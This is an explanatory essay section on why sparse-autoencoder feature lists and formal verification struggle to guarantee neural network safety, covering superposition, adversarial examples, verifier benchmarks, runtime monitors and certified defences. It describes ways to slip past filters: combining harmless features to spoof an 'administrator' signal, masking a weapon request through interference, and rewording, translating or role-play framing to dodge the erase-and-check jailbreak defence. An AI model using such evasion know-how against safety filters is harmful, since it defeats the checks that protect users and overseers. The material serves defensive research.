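SAEs are trained to reconstruct accurately on average, and using an entry for something that almost never occurs barely improves that average. A concept that comes up once in 100 million tokens would appear about 80 times in the 8 billion tokens that Paulo and Belrose used. A secret phrase planted in a model to trigger bad behaviour might not appear at all. In Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs, the features that activated least often tended to be the ones that no other SAE had found, although some unmatched features activated often.

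Nobody knows how long a complete list would be. If Amodei's figures are right, the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet cover at most 3% of its concepts. According to Smith, Anthropic's researchers suspected there were orders of magnitude more features than their largest SAE had found.

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is sceptical of the argument that lists of features need to be longer because models can recall many facts for which no sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found a feature. Unless a model needs a separate direction for each thing it knows, this does not show that features are missing. A longer list is also not always better, because a large enough SAE could give each training example its own feature.

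### Errors in the reconstruction and the labels

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how large the leftover part *e* can get in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Around each test sentence, they took a region of activations meant to cover versions of the sentence with words swapped for synonyms. In each layer, they looked for the largest error in any of the 768 numbers that make up the activations. They used an attack to find an error that definitely occurs, and a proof to find a limit that no error in the region exceeds.

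In layer 1 the proven limit was typically below 1. The reworded inputs themselves changed the model's activations by about that much, so an error of this size is not negligible. In later layers, both the errors found by attack and the proven limits were larger, and Ladner and Althoff think the SAEs there may be too inaccurate to interpret. Retraining one SAE in layer 6 with a method designed with the proof in mind reduced its proven limit by about 90%.

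A list of features with only a small error can still omit an important feature. For example, a missing feature with a strength of 27 would change each of the 768 numbers by less than 1 if its direction were spread evenly over them. To satisfy premise 2, researchers would also have to prove that no error within the limit can change the network's behaviour.

The labels add a separate source of error. Researchers usually have a language model write them from examples of text that activate each feature. Paulo and Belrose tested each label in two of their SAEs on 100 passages that activated its feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Random guessing would get about half of the passages right. The passages were also ordinary text, where labels should work best.

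A high interpretability score doesn't show that the model has learned the concept. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders get similar scores on trained language models and on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Ladner and Althoff found that rewording a sentence can change which features are most active.

Smith questions whether a feature can have one fixed label. In small Pythia models, he found features that help track whether a noun is singular or plural. Judging by the text that activated them most strongly, many seemed to have a narrower meaning that differed from their role in the circuit he was studying. A feature may also keep track of a step in the model's calculation, like a counter in a computer program. Such a feature might make no sense to someone who sees only the text that activates it.

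### Harmful processing without a harmful feature

The bracket counter shows that a network can go wrong without any suspicious feature. The network had features for opening brackets and for the average depth of the list, and the researchers understood both. It failed because it compared an average with a fixed threshold, which gives the wrong answer when a list is very long. Finding this error required following the calculation, because inspecting each feature separately would not have revealed it.

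Smith makes a more general argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can behave as though it follows a rule without storing the rule anywhere. A chess program may always move its knights legally because many small computations combine to produce legal moves, without any feature that represents how knights move. Smith doesn't claim to have shown that language models work this way, and many of their features do correspond to simple concepts. But if any harmful behaviour arises this way, premise 4 is false, however long the list of features is.

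Premise 5 also requires more than a list of features. Researchers usually infer what activates a feature from examples, which can't rule out that very different inputs activate it too. To find every such input, they would have to work backwards through all the layers before the feature.

### Five features in two dimensions

A list of features may not rule out harmful processing even when it is complete, the reconstruction is exact and every label is right. Suppose a network stores five features, A to E, in two numbers, with their directions spaced evenly, 72 degrees apart.

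To find out how strongly A is present, a later layer measures how far the activations point in A's direction. Other features affect this reading because their directions overlap with A's. Each contributes its strength multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. This is cos 72° = 0.309 for the neighbours B and E, and cos 144° = −0.809 for C and D on the far side. With small letters for the strengths of the features,

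reading of A = *a* + 0.309(*b* + *e*) − 0.809(*c* + *d*).

Suppose that strengths run from 0 to 1 and that the later layer treats A as present whenever the reading is above 0.5.

| Features present at full strength | Reading of A | Layer treats A as |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | present |
| B | 0.309 | absent |
| B and E | 0.618 | present |
| A and C | 0.191 | absent |

Suppose A means "the user is an administrator", B means "the text is formal" and E means "the text mentions server logs". Neither B nor E has any effect alone, but a formal message that mentions server logs makes the network treat an ordinary user as an administrator. A filter that looks for harmful features in the input would not reject this message.

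Reading the activations doesn't help, because the arrows for B and E add up to an arrow in A's direction with length 0.618. The two activations are therefore the same as when A alone is present at strength 0.618. Any detector that reads only these activations must give the same answer in both cases, so it will repeat the network's mistake.

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. If A meant "this is a request for a weapon", an attacker could hide such a request by adding the harmless feature C. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because detecting A alongside C would require a threshold below 0.191, which B alone would exceed.

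The same calculation works for any number of features. If each direction has length 1, the reading of feature *j* is

*a*ⱼ + the sum of *a*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ) over all other features *i*.

In large networks, each overlap is usually much smaller than in this example, and an ordinary input activates only a few features, so the sum stays small.

Someone who knew every overlap could prove a worst-case guarantee for one feature in one layer. If no overlap is larger than 0.01 and no strength is above 1, then 50 other features can add at most 0.5, which is not enough to cross the threshold. But this guarantee covers only inputs that activate at most 50 other features, and an attacker would try to activate more.

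### Interference as an explanation of adversarial inputs

Elhage and colleagues noticed that this interference might explain why small changes to an input can fool a network. In their small test networks, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. The five-feature example shows how this works. Suppose an attacker can change the five strengths by small amounts whose squares add up to *δ*². If each feature had its own dimension, the attacker could move the reading of A by at most *δ*. With the five directions packed into two dimensions, the best attack changes every feature a little and moves the reading by

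*δ* × √(1² + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) ≈ 1.58 *δ*.

Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much this matters in real networks, and two groups took up the question in 2025.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) began with a simple task whose right answer they could calculate after any change to the input. A small network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer numbers than there are classes, and has to pick the class with the most evidence. Stevinson and colleagues proved which small change would most push the network to prefer one class to another. This change alters the evidence for each class in proportion to how much that class's direction in the compressed space overlaps with the difference between the two classes' directions.

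They then ran a standard attack that searches for harmful changes step by step, without information about the overlaps. It found nearly the same changes as the calculated attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored about 0. When the network had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempts produced a successful attack, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

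Interference could also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. Stevinson and colleagues varied which kinds of evidence tended to appear together in the training data. When the data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions, 98% of attacks transferred from one to another, compared with 5% when the data allowed different arrangements.

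The evidence from real image classifiers was weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to sort photographs into ten classes, with a narrow layer before the final decision. In one case, an attack that made a truck look like a car also weakened the network's evidence for "horse" and strengthened it for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but 0.16 when it had ten, yet attacks still succeeded with ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

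Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when features sat in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, a standard defence that trains networks on attacked examples, reduced the superposition.

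Gorton and Lewis also tested a real network, the standard image classifier ResNet18. Nobody can adjust superposition directly in such a network, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the more robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because adversarial training may have made the activations easier to reconstruct in some other way. If they are right, features are hardest to list in the least robust networks, where a list is most needed.

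They also counted how many SAE features were active in 100,000 ordinary images and in attacked ones. Under a strong attack, the average rose from 126 to 351 in the last stage of the network and by 10 to 40% in earlier stages. This fits the idea that attackers activate many features to create interference. A filter that rejects images with unusually high counts could miss a weaker attack, which raised the last-stage average only from 126 to 128.

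If interference is the cause, a filter has to exclude combinations of features as well as individual ones. A list of 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs, and larger groups add more. The sum over overlaps avoids checking each combination separately, but only within one layer. Gorton and Lewis point out that the unwanted activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where an attacker can use interference again.

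Engineers could instead give each feature its own dimension, as in the small networks that nobody managed to attack. But superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, so without it engineers would have to accept a less capable network or use many more neurons.

### Real patterns that people can't see

Six years earlier, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues had explained the same attacks differently in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that a classifier uses any pattern that helps it predict the right label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are real but fragile, so a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

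They define this for two classes, with *y* = +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature *g(x)* is useful if the average of *y g(x)* over the data is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input. A feature can easily be useful without being robustly useful. Here "feature" means any numerical property of the input, so it doesn't need a direction of its own inside a network.

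In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on deliberately mislabelled pictures. They altered each picture very slightly, so that an existing classifier put it in another class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The tiny change was almost the only connection between each training picture and its label, so the changes for the label "cat" must have contained real information that a classifier can use to recognise cats.

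In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the patterns that an adversarially trained classifier relies on. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier that resisted attacks much better than usual. They concluded that the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data. They don't claim that fragile patterns cause every adversarial input.

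Under this explanation, a complete list would include the fragile patterns, but nobody could give them a meaningful label. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce explanations people can understand may hide what the model is using. A filter also couldn't reject every picture that contains a fragile cat pattern, because ordinary pictures of cats contain it too. It would need a rule for conflicts, such as a fragile cat pattern in a picture that otherwise shows a dog, and applying that rule would require a reliable way to recognise the dog.

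Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that these patterns should count as features. They used four training methods, including three that learn from pictures without labels. For each method, they divided the accuracy from fragile patterns alone by the accuracy from complete pictures, and did the same for robust patterns. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for fragile patterns and 0.791 for robust ones. On a harder set with 200 classes, it was 0.134 and 0.672. Li and colleagues see the fragile patterns as shortcuts that work mainly for one way of training. They also found that classifiers trained only on robust patterns resisted stronger attacks less well than Ilyas and colleagues had suggested.

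Both explanations may be partly right. Gorton and Lewis think the mislabelled pictures worked as training data because the attacks had activated interfering combinations of useful circuits. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's answer.

The two explanations make different predictions about a network with enough room for every feature. If interference between features is the whole cause, the attacks should stop working. If the data contain fragile patterns that help with prediction, the network will still learn them, and an attacker can still reverse them. Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers remained vulnerable with one dimension per class, but this doesn't settle the question. They widened only the layer before the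 final decision, so features in the earlier layers may still have overlapped.

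## Proving properties of whole regions of inputs

Unlike a list of features, formal verification doesn't require people to understand and trust labels, or to know what any neuron represents. A verifier is a program that treats a trained network as a long formula and tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a chosen set. A successful proof is a worst-case guarantee, like Su and Wassermann's theorem about database queries. It is hard to find a set of inputs that is small enough for the verifier to handle and still worth having a guarantee about.

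### The question a verifier answers

The user chooses a region *R* of inputs and a set *U* of unacceptable outputs. The verifier then tries to answer one question:

is there an input *x* in *R* for which *f(x)* is in *U*?

A proof that the answer is no covers every input in *R*. If the answer is yes, the verifier should produce such an input, called a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. The verifier may also run out of time or give up.

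In a typical query about an image classifier, *R* contains one photograph and every version of it in which no pixel value has changed by more than a small amount *ε*. *U* contains every output that gives the highest score to a label other than the photograph's. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down on the usual scale of 256 levels, *R* contains up to 3^3072 images, or about 10^1,466. That is too many to test one at a time, but for some small networks a verifier can determine in under two minutes whether any image in *R* produces an output in *U*.

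### Bounds for a network with two neurons

The most common nonlinear step in a neural network is ReLU, which replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Take the tiny network

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), for *x* from 0 to 2.

The output rises with *x* until *x* = 1 and then stays at 1, so its true range is 0 to 1.

The simplest way for a verifier to find the range is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each number in the network. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is sound, since it includes every possible output, but it is far too wide. An output of 2 would require *x* to be 2 for the first neuron and at most 1 for the second, which is impossible. If outputs above 1.5 were unacceptable, interval arithmetic could not rule them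 out, although none exist.

The verifier can do better by keeping *x* as a symbol and splitting the region at *x* = 1, where the second neuron switches on:

- For *x* from 0 to 1, the second neuron is off, so *y* = *x*, which ranges from 0 to 1.
- For *x* from 1 to 2, both neurons are on, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

Together these give the exact range. Splitting without the symbol would not be enough, because interval arithmetic still gives 0 to 2 on the right half.

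If *n* neurons could each be on or off, there are up to 2^*n* cases, which is hopeless for a large network. Verifiers therefore try to avoid splitting by enclosing each uncertain neuron between two straight lines. Here ReLU(*x* − 1) is never above *x*/2 and never below *α*(*x* − 1), for any slope *α* between 0 and 1. This gives

*x*/2 ≤ *y* ≤ *x* − *α*(*x* − 1).

With *α* = 1 the upper limit is 1, so in this small case the lines give the exact range without a split. They rarely do so in networks with many layers.

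Carrying such limits through the network layer by layer is called bound propagation. In branch and bound, which combines bound propagation with splitting, the verifier computes limits for the whole region and splits it only if they are too loose to settle the question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the field's annual contest work this way, using graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts slopes like *α* automatically to tighten the limits.

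### Running the calculation backwards

Suppose that outputs above 0.8 are bad. On the left half of the region, *y* = *x*, so inputs above 0.8 are bad. On the right half, *y* is always 1, so every input is bad. The network therefore misprocesses exactly the inputs above 0.8. A filter that rejects those inputs rejects every bad input and no good ones, and it can be derived directly from the network's weights.

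The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that lead to them. Verification comes closest to describing the bad inputs in advance when it computes the preimage of the bad outputs. For a ReLU network, if linear inequalities define the region and the bad outputs, the exact preimage consists of flat-sided pieces called polytopes, with at most one for each combination of neurons that are on and off. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexamples when an exact analysis is feasible. With many neurons there are usually far too many pieces to compute, so researchers approximate the preimage.

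*PREMAP* (2024) describes how to use straight-line bounds to build one polytope that lies inside the true preimage and another that contains it. In the two-neuron network, *y* is at least *x*/2, so every input above 1.6 is certainly bad. With *α* = 0, *y* is at most *x*, so only inputs above 0.8 can be bad. A sound filter has to reject every input above 0.8, because one that rejected only inputs above 1.6 would accept *x* = 1, which is bad. The slope matters too, because with *α* = 1, which was the best choice for finding the range, the upper bound on *y* is 1 everywhere and the filter would have to reject every input.

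*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) mainly describes how to compute the inner set, but also explains how to adapt the method to the outer one. For the outer set, the program uses upper bounds instead of lower ones and tries to shrink the set rather than enlarge it. At each step, it splits the part of the region where the approximation has the most excess volume. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) also focuses on ReLU networks, but its method extends to other activation functions that straight lines can enclose.

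*PREMAP* includes a vehicle-parking task in which each input has two coordinates and the true preimage of one decision is a square. Splitting the input region works well there, but for a photograph with 3,072 values, cutting every dimension in half once would produce 2^3072 pieces. The user also has to define the bad outputs with a formula. That is easy for a condition like "the output is above 0.8", but nobody has a formula that separates harmful paragraphs from harmless ones.

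### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who built an early verifier called Reluplex, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

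The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false makes every statement in a list true, where each statement looks like "*x*₁, or not *x*₂, or *x*₃". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁ − *x*₃)

equals 1 when this statement is false and 0 otherwise. A network can have one such neuron for each statement and subtract them all from 1, so that its first output reaches 1 only if every statement is true. To rule out in-between values such as 0.5, a second output adds up ReLU(*x*ᵢ) − ReLU(2*x*ᵢ − 1) for all the variables. This sum is zero only if each variable is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

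The 2026 competition included 100 networks of this general kind, built from puzzles with up to 100 variables and known answers. Four tools got all 100 right. NP-completeness describes how hard the worst cases become as networks grow, so it does not mean that any particular network is too hard to verify.

Fast methods can fail to prove true claims. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any ReLU network that classifies three points on a line, there is a true claim about a region around one of them that interval arithmetic can't prove. They also studied networks with one hidden layer that classify points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. If there are at least 2/*a* + 5 points (rounded up), where *a* is at most 1, interval arithmetic can't prove for any such network that the label stays the same within a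 distance *a* of every point. With *a* = 0.5, the limit applies from nine points. The weakness is in the proof method, since some networks with one hidden layer are robust at all nine points.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) mentions a more encouraging theorem, that networks suited to interval arithmetic can approximate the functions people want, but constructing such a network from the theorem would probably take exponential effort. In practice, researchers have used tighter bounds and trained networks to be easier to verify. According to Mirman and colleagues, when a network has had ordinary training, verifiers succeed on only a small percentage of the images that nobody can attack.

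### What verifiers can handle in 2026

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when seven tools competed, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Thirteen took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on six of the benchmarks.

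| Benchmark | Parameters | Values in each input | Proved | Counterexample found | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
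| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Katz and colleagues first wrote the properties for the collision-avoidance networks for their 2017 study, when checking one took anywhere from seconds to days and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

A network's parameter count doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16, an image classifier, is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries. Some of these queries allowed changes to only one pixel, and others to every pixel. The transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them further to make verification possible. Each transformer query allowed a change of 1/255 per pixel value, an eighth of the usual 8/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer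 queries. But the designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that this benchmark may not reveal when a tool falsely claims a proof.

When a network has few inputs, the region can cover every input it will receive. One set of 12 queries concerned small networks meant to certify that a control system stays safe. Each network takes two to six numbers describing the system's state, and the property had to hold for every state within fixed limits. Three tools answered all 12 queries correctly, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. Such a proof is a worst-case guarantee for the whole input space, and the only filter needed is a check that each number is within its limits.

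For photographs, certified accuracy gives a better sense of the usual result. It is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. One network in the 2026 report, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs to achieve high certified accuracy, had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 scored 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks of this kind, 5% of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

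A proof also depends on the verifier having no bugs. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, the organisers penalised even α,β-CROWN for one answer. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months mostly by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write the code, came second with no penalties in the main track, but a clean record on test queries does not prove that a program is correct. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

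Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks run on hardware that rounds every result. A verifier may therefore find an input very close to a boundary safe when it is unsafe on the hardware. The 2026 rules specify which software checks counterexamples. This makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't remove the mismatch.

None of the benchmarks described in the report involves a model that writes text. The largest network whose size it lists is VGG16, with 138 million parameters, while chat models have billions. The team behind NeuralSAT, another entrant, has begun work on GPT models in the 2026 paper *ZonoGPT*.

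### Conditions on neurons and on robustness

Researchers have also used verifiers to justify simple rules about a network's activations. In the two-neuron network, whenever the second neuron is on, the output is 1. Someone could enforce a limit on the output by checking that neuron, without knowing what it represents.

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) searched for rules like this in larger networks. They looked for patterns of neurons being on or off that always lead to a particular output. They drew candidate patterns from data, then used Reluplex to check whether every input with a given pattern led to that output. Some patterns correspond to a polytope of inputs, while others refer only to neurons in a hidden layer. They applied the method to a classifier of handwritten digits and to the collision-avoidance networks.

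A proven pattern can serve as an acceptance rule, but its value depends on which output property was proven. An operator can rely on a pattern that guarantees an aircraft will not receive a certain dangerous instruction. If the pattern guarantees only that the classifier will answer "7", the picture may still show a 1, because the proof concerns what the network does and nobody has a formula for what the picture shows.

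*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2021) describes a monitor that records the neuron activation patterns that occur in the training data and raises an alarm when a new input produces an unfamiliar one. Slight noise in the input can trigger false alarms, so Cheng computes sound limits on each neuron's value when a training input changes by up to a chosen amount, and adds every pattern within those limits to the record. The monitor then provably raises no alarm for any input that close to a training example.

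The monitor is guaranteed to accept any training image changed by less than the chosen amount, even if an attacker chose the change to fool the network. Acceptance therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will process an input correctly. The method is better suited to warning engineers about unfamiliar road scenes than to protecting against attacks.

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes running a verifier on each input as it arrives to find its robustness radius, the largest distance within which every other input gets the same label. Adversarial inputs often lie just across a boundary between two labels, so they tend to have a small radius. The method therefore rejects any input whose radius is below a threshold.

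Exact checks took 11 seconds each on a network of about 100 neurons. Liu and colleagues therefore switched to a faster method that proves a lower limit on the radius. On the same network, this limit was between 44% and 100% of the true radius, apart from cases where it was zero. They then tested the filter on a larger digit classifier with 98.6% accuracy, using 100 inputs of each type. With a threshold of 0.01, it rejected:

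- 75% of the ordinary images that the network misclassified
- 95% to 100% of the adversarial images, depending on the attack
- 3% of the images that the network classified correctly

The results were worse for CIFAR-10 photographs, where the network was only 73.7% accurate. The radius was of little use for telling correctly classified images from those produced by FGSM, a simple attack that changes every pixel in one step.

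A large radius proves only that the network gives the same answer for all nearby inputs, and that answer could be wrong. A quarter of the ordinary mistakes on digits passed the filter for this reason. An attacker who knows about the filter could also keep altering an image after its label changes, to move it further from the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues found that FGSM images with larger changes had larger radii. Although the filter uses a verifier, the evidence that it catches bad inputs comes from testing.

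### Regions that are supposed to match a meaning

Turning a face by five degrees changes many pixels by a large amount, so the new picture lies far outside any small region around the old one. That small region is also full of faintly speckled images that no camera would produce. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues tried to define regions that people would recognise in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021). Their classifier shares its first layers, called an encoder, with a network that generates images. The encoder turns each picture into a short list of numbers, and ideally one number controls the angle of the face, another the lighting, and so on. They used bound propagation to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same while one of these numbers varies.

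In their ImageNet test, the proofs covered changes about 25% larger, measured in pixels, than a comparable method that works directly on pixels, at the same verified accuracy of 88%. They also turn the results into an input filter. The user encodes a new image and checks whether the number for, say, the angle is within the verified range.

The filter accepts some inputs that the proofs don't cover. Each proof covers one training image with one number varied, but the range given to the user is calculated from the average and spread of the ranges for all the training images. A new face at a permitted angle may differ from every training image in other ways, and then no proof applies to it. The proofs also begin after the encoder, so they don't show that the number labelled "angle" measures the angle. Lists of labelled features have the same problem.

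The sentence-classification benchmark in the 2026 competition makes a similar attempt with language. It uses sentences from two collections, one about whether a chatbot admits to being a machine and the other about medical questions. Its designers altered the spelling and wording of each sentence and had a language model paraphrase it. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turned each version into a list of numbers. The region to verify was the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the versions of one sentence. A small classifier had to give every point in the box the same label.

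α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. The designers suggest that verified classifiers could screen inputs for larger systems. But a proof covers a new paraphrase only if Sentence-BERT happens to place it inside the box, and nobody has proved that it will. The counterexamples are hard to interpret too, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. Even a complete set of proofs would describe 1,080 boxes, with no assurance that they contain all the ways of asking the same things.

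### Proving that a filter will catch altered inputs

A filter doesn't need protection in both directions. A spammer tries to make spam look like ordinary mail and never the reverse. Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, uses this to simplify the proof. His classifier first transforms the input with a function *φ* and then computes a score *g*, and a positive score means spam. The design makes *g* convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards and never dips below a tangent. The tangent at the current input therefore gives a lower limit on the score everywhere else. The input stays in the spam class for any change smaller than

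*r* = *g*(*φ*(*x*)) / (*L* × *s*),

where *s* is the steepness of *g* at that point and *L* limits how much *φ* can magnify a change. If the score is 6, the steepness is 2 and *L* is 1, the radius is 3. The calculation takes milliseconds. It guarantees nothing about spam that the classifier already accepts.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) applied the same one-sided idea to chat models in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding a string of nonsense tokens. Their defence, erase-and-check, creates many shortened versions of the prompt by removing tokens, then runs the filter on the original and each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

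Suppose that the filter flags a harmful prompt *P*, and an attacker adds up to *d* tokens to the end. Erase-and-check tries removing the last token, then the last two, and so on up to *d*, so one of the shortened versions is exactly *P*. Because the filter flags *P*, erase-and-check rejects the whole prompt. This proof holds for any filter and any added text of up to *d* tokens, and it requires no analysis of the chat model.

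The cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For additions at the end, the filter runs *d* + 1 times, or 21 times for *d* = 20. If the attacker may insert one unbroken block anywhere in a prompt of *n* tokens, the number of runs grows roughly as *n* × *d*. If the attacker may scatter the tokens throughout the prompt, the filter has to check every way of removing up to *d* of them:

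C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*),

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tokens from *n*. For a prompt of 100 tokens, this is 166,751 runs when *d* = 3 and about 7 × 10^20 when *d* = 20.

Extra checks also cause more false alarms, because a harmless prompt passes only if the filter accepts every shortened version of it. "How do I kill a frozen process?" could be flagged because one shortened version is "How do I kill a". With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified more than 90% of their harmful prompts against up to 20 tokens added at the end, and more than 90% of the safe prompts still passed.

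The certificate covers only harmful prompts that the filter already recognises in their original form, repeated word for word with a limited number of added tokens. If the filter misses a prompt *P*, erase-and-check provides no guarantee for *P* with additions. An attacker can also avoid the guarantee by rewording a recognised prompt, translating it or presenting it as a scene in a play.

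## Proofs built from a reverse-engineered algorithm

Proofs from general-purpose verifiers usually cover a small region around one example. Researchers who know which algorithm a network has learned can sometimes group the inputs it handles in the same way and prove something about every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tries this on small transformers that pick out the largest of four numbers.

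### How the network finds the largest number

Each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The network scores every number from 0 to 63, and its answer is the one with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

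The networks have one attention head and no layers of neurons. The head works from the last position in the sequence and can read all four numbers. If we ignore the small effects of position, the score for a possible answer *t* is

score(*t*) = *w*₁ copy(*x*₁, *t*) + *w*₂ copy(*x*₂, *t*) + *w*₃ copy(*x*₃, *t*) + *w*₄ copy(*x*₄, *t*) + direct(*x*₄, *t*),

where the *x*s are the four numbers and the *w*s are attention weights that add up to 1. The weights come from the attention circuit and the "copy" terms from the copying circuit. The last term is a direct path that skips the head and depends only on the final number.

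Gross and colleagues found that the attention circuit gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 30, the number 40 therefore gets over 200,000 times as much weight as 30. The copying circuit then gives the highest score to whichever number the head is attending to. The direct path and the numbers' positions have little effect. When the researchers deleted the position effects from the attention circuit, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

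This description also suggests where the networks might fail. The copying circuit is unreliable for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, because it can give the highest score to a different number. Only 7^4 = 2,401 sequences, or 0.014% of the total, consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. Training would have included only about 55 of them, which may be why a network copies these numbers badly.

Near-ties are another risk. If the sequence has one 50 and three 49s, the attention weights on the 50 and on the 49s combined are in the ratio 3.4 to 3, so 50 gets only 53% of the attention. At its average strength, the copying circuit would then score 50 about 1.5 points above 49. Typical values in the direct path are about 2.5, large enough to change the answer.

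### What counts as a proof

Nothing so far is a proof. To get one, Gross and colleagues wrote a program *C* that takes a network's weights and calculates a number, and then proved mathematically that for every network *M* with this architecture,

*C*(*M*) ≤ accuracy of *M*.

This inequality has to be proved only once. Running *C* on a particular network then completes the proof for that network. Checking the proof requires repeating the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in *C*.

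Two versions of *C* are easy to write. One always returns 0, which makes the proof very short but the bound vacuous. The other runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion. The hope is that someone who understands the network can write a *C* that takes far fewer operations than brute force and still gives a bound close to the exact accuracy.

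A mistaken interpretation can't make the result false, because *C* works from the network's real weights and the inequality holds for any weights. If a network didn't attend to larger numbers, *C* would return a low value. This is a big advantage over a list of labelled features, where a wrong label can invalidate the whole argument.

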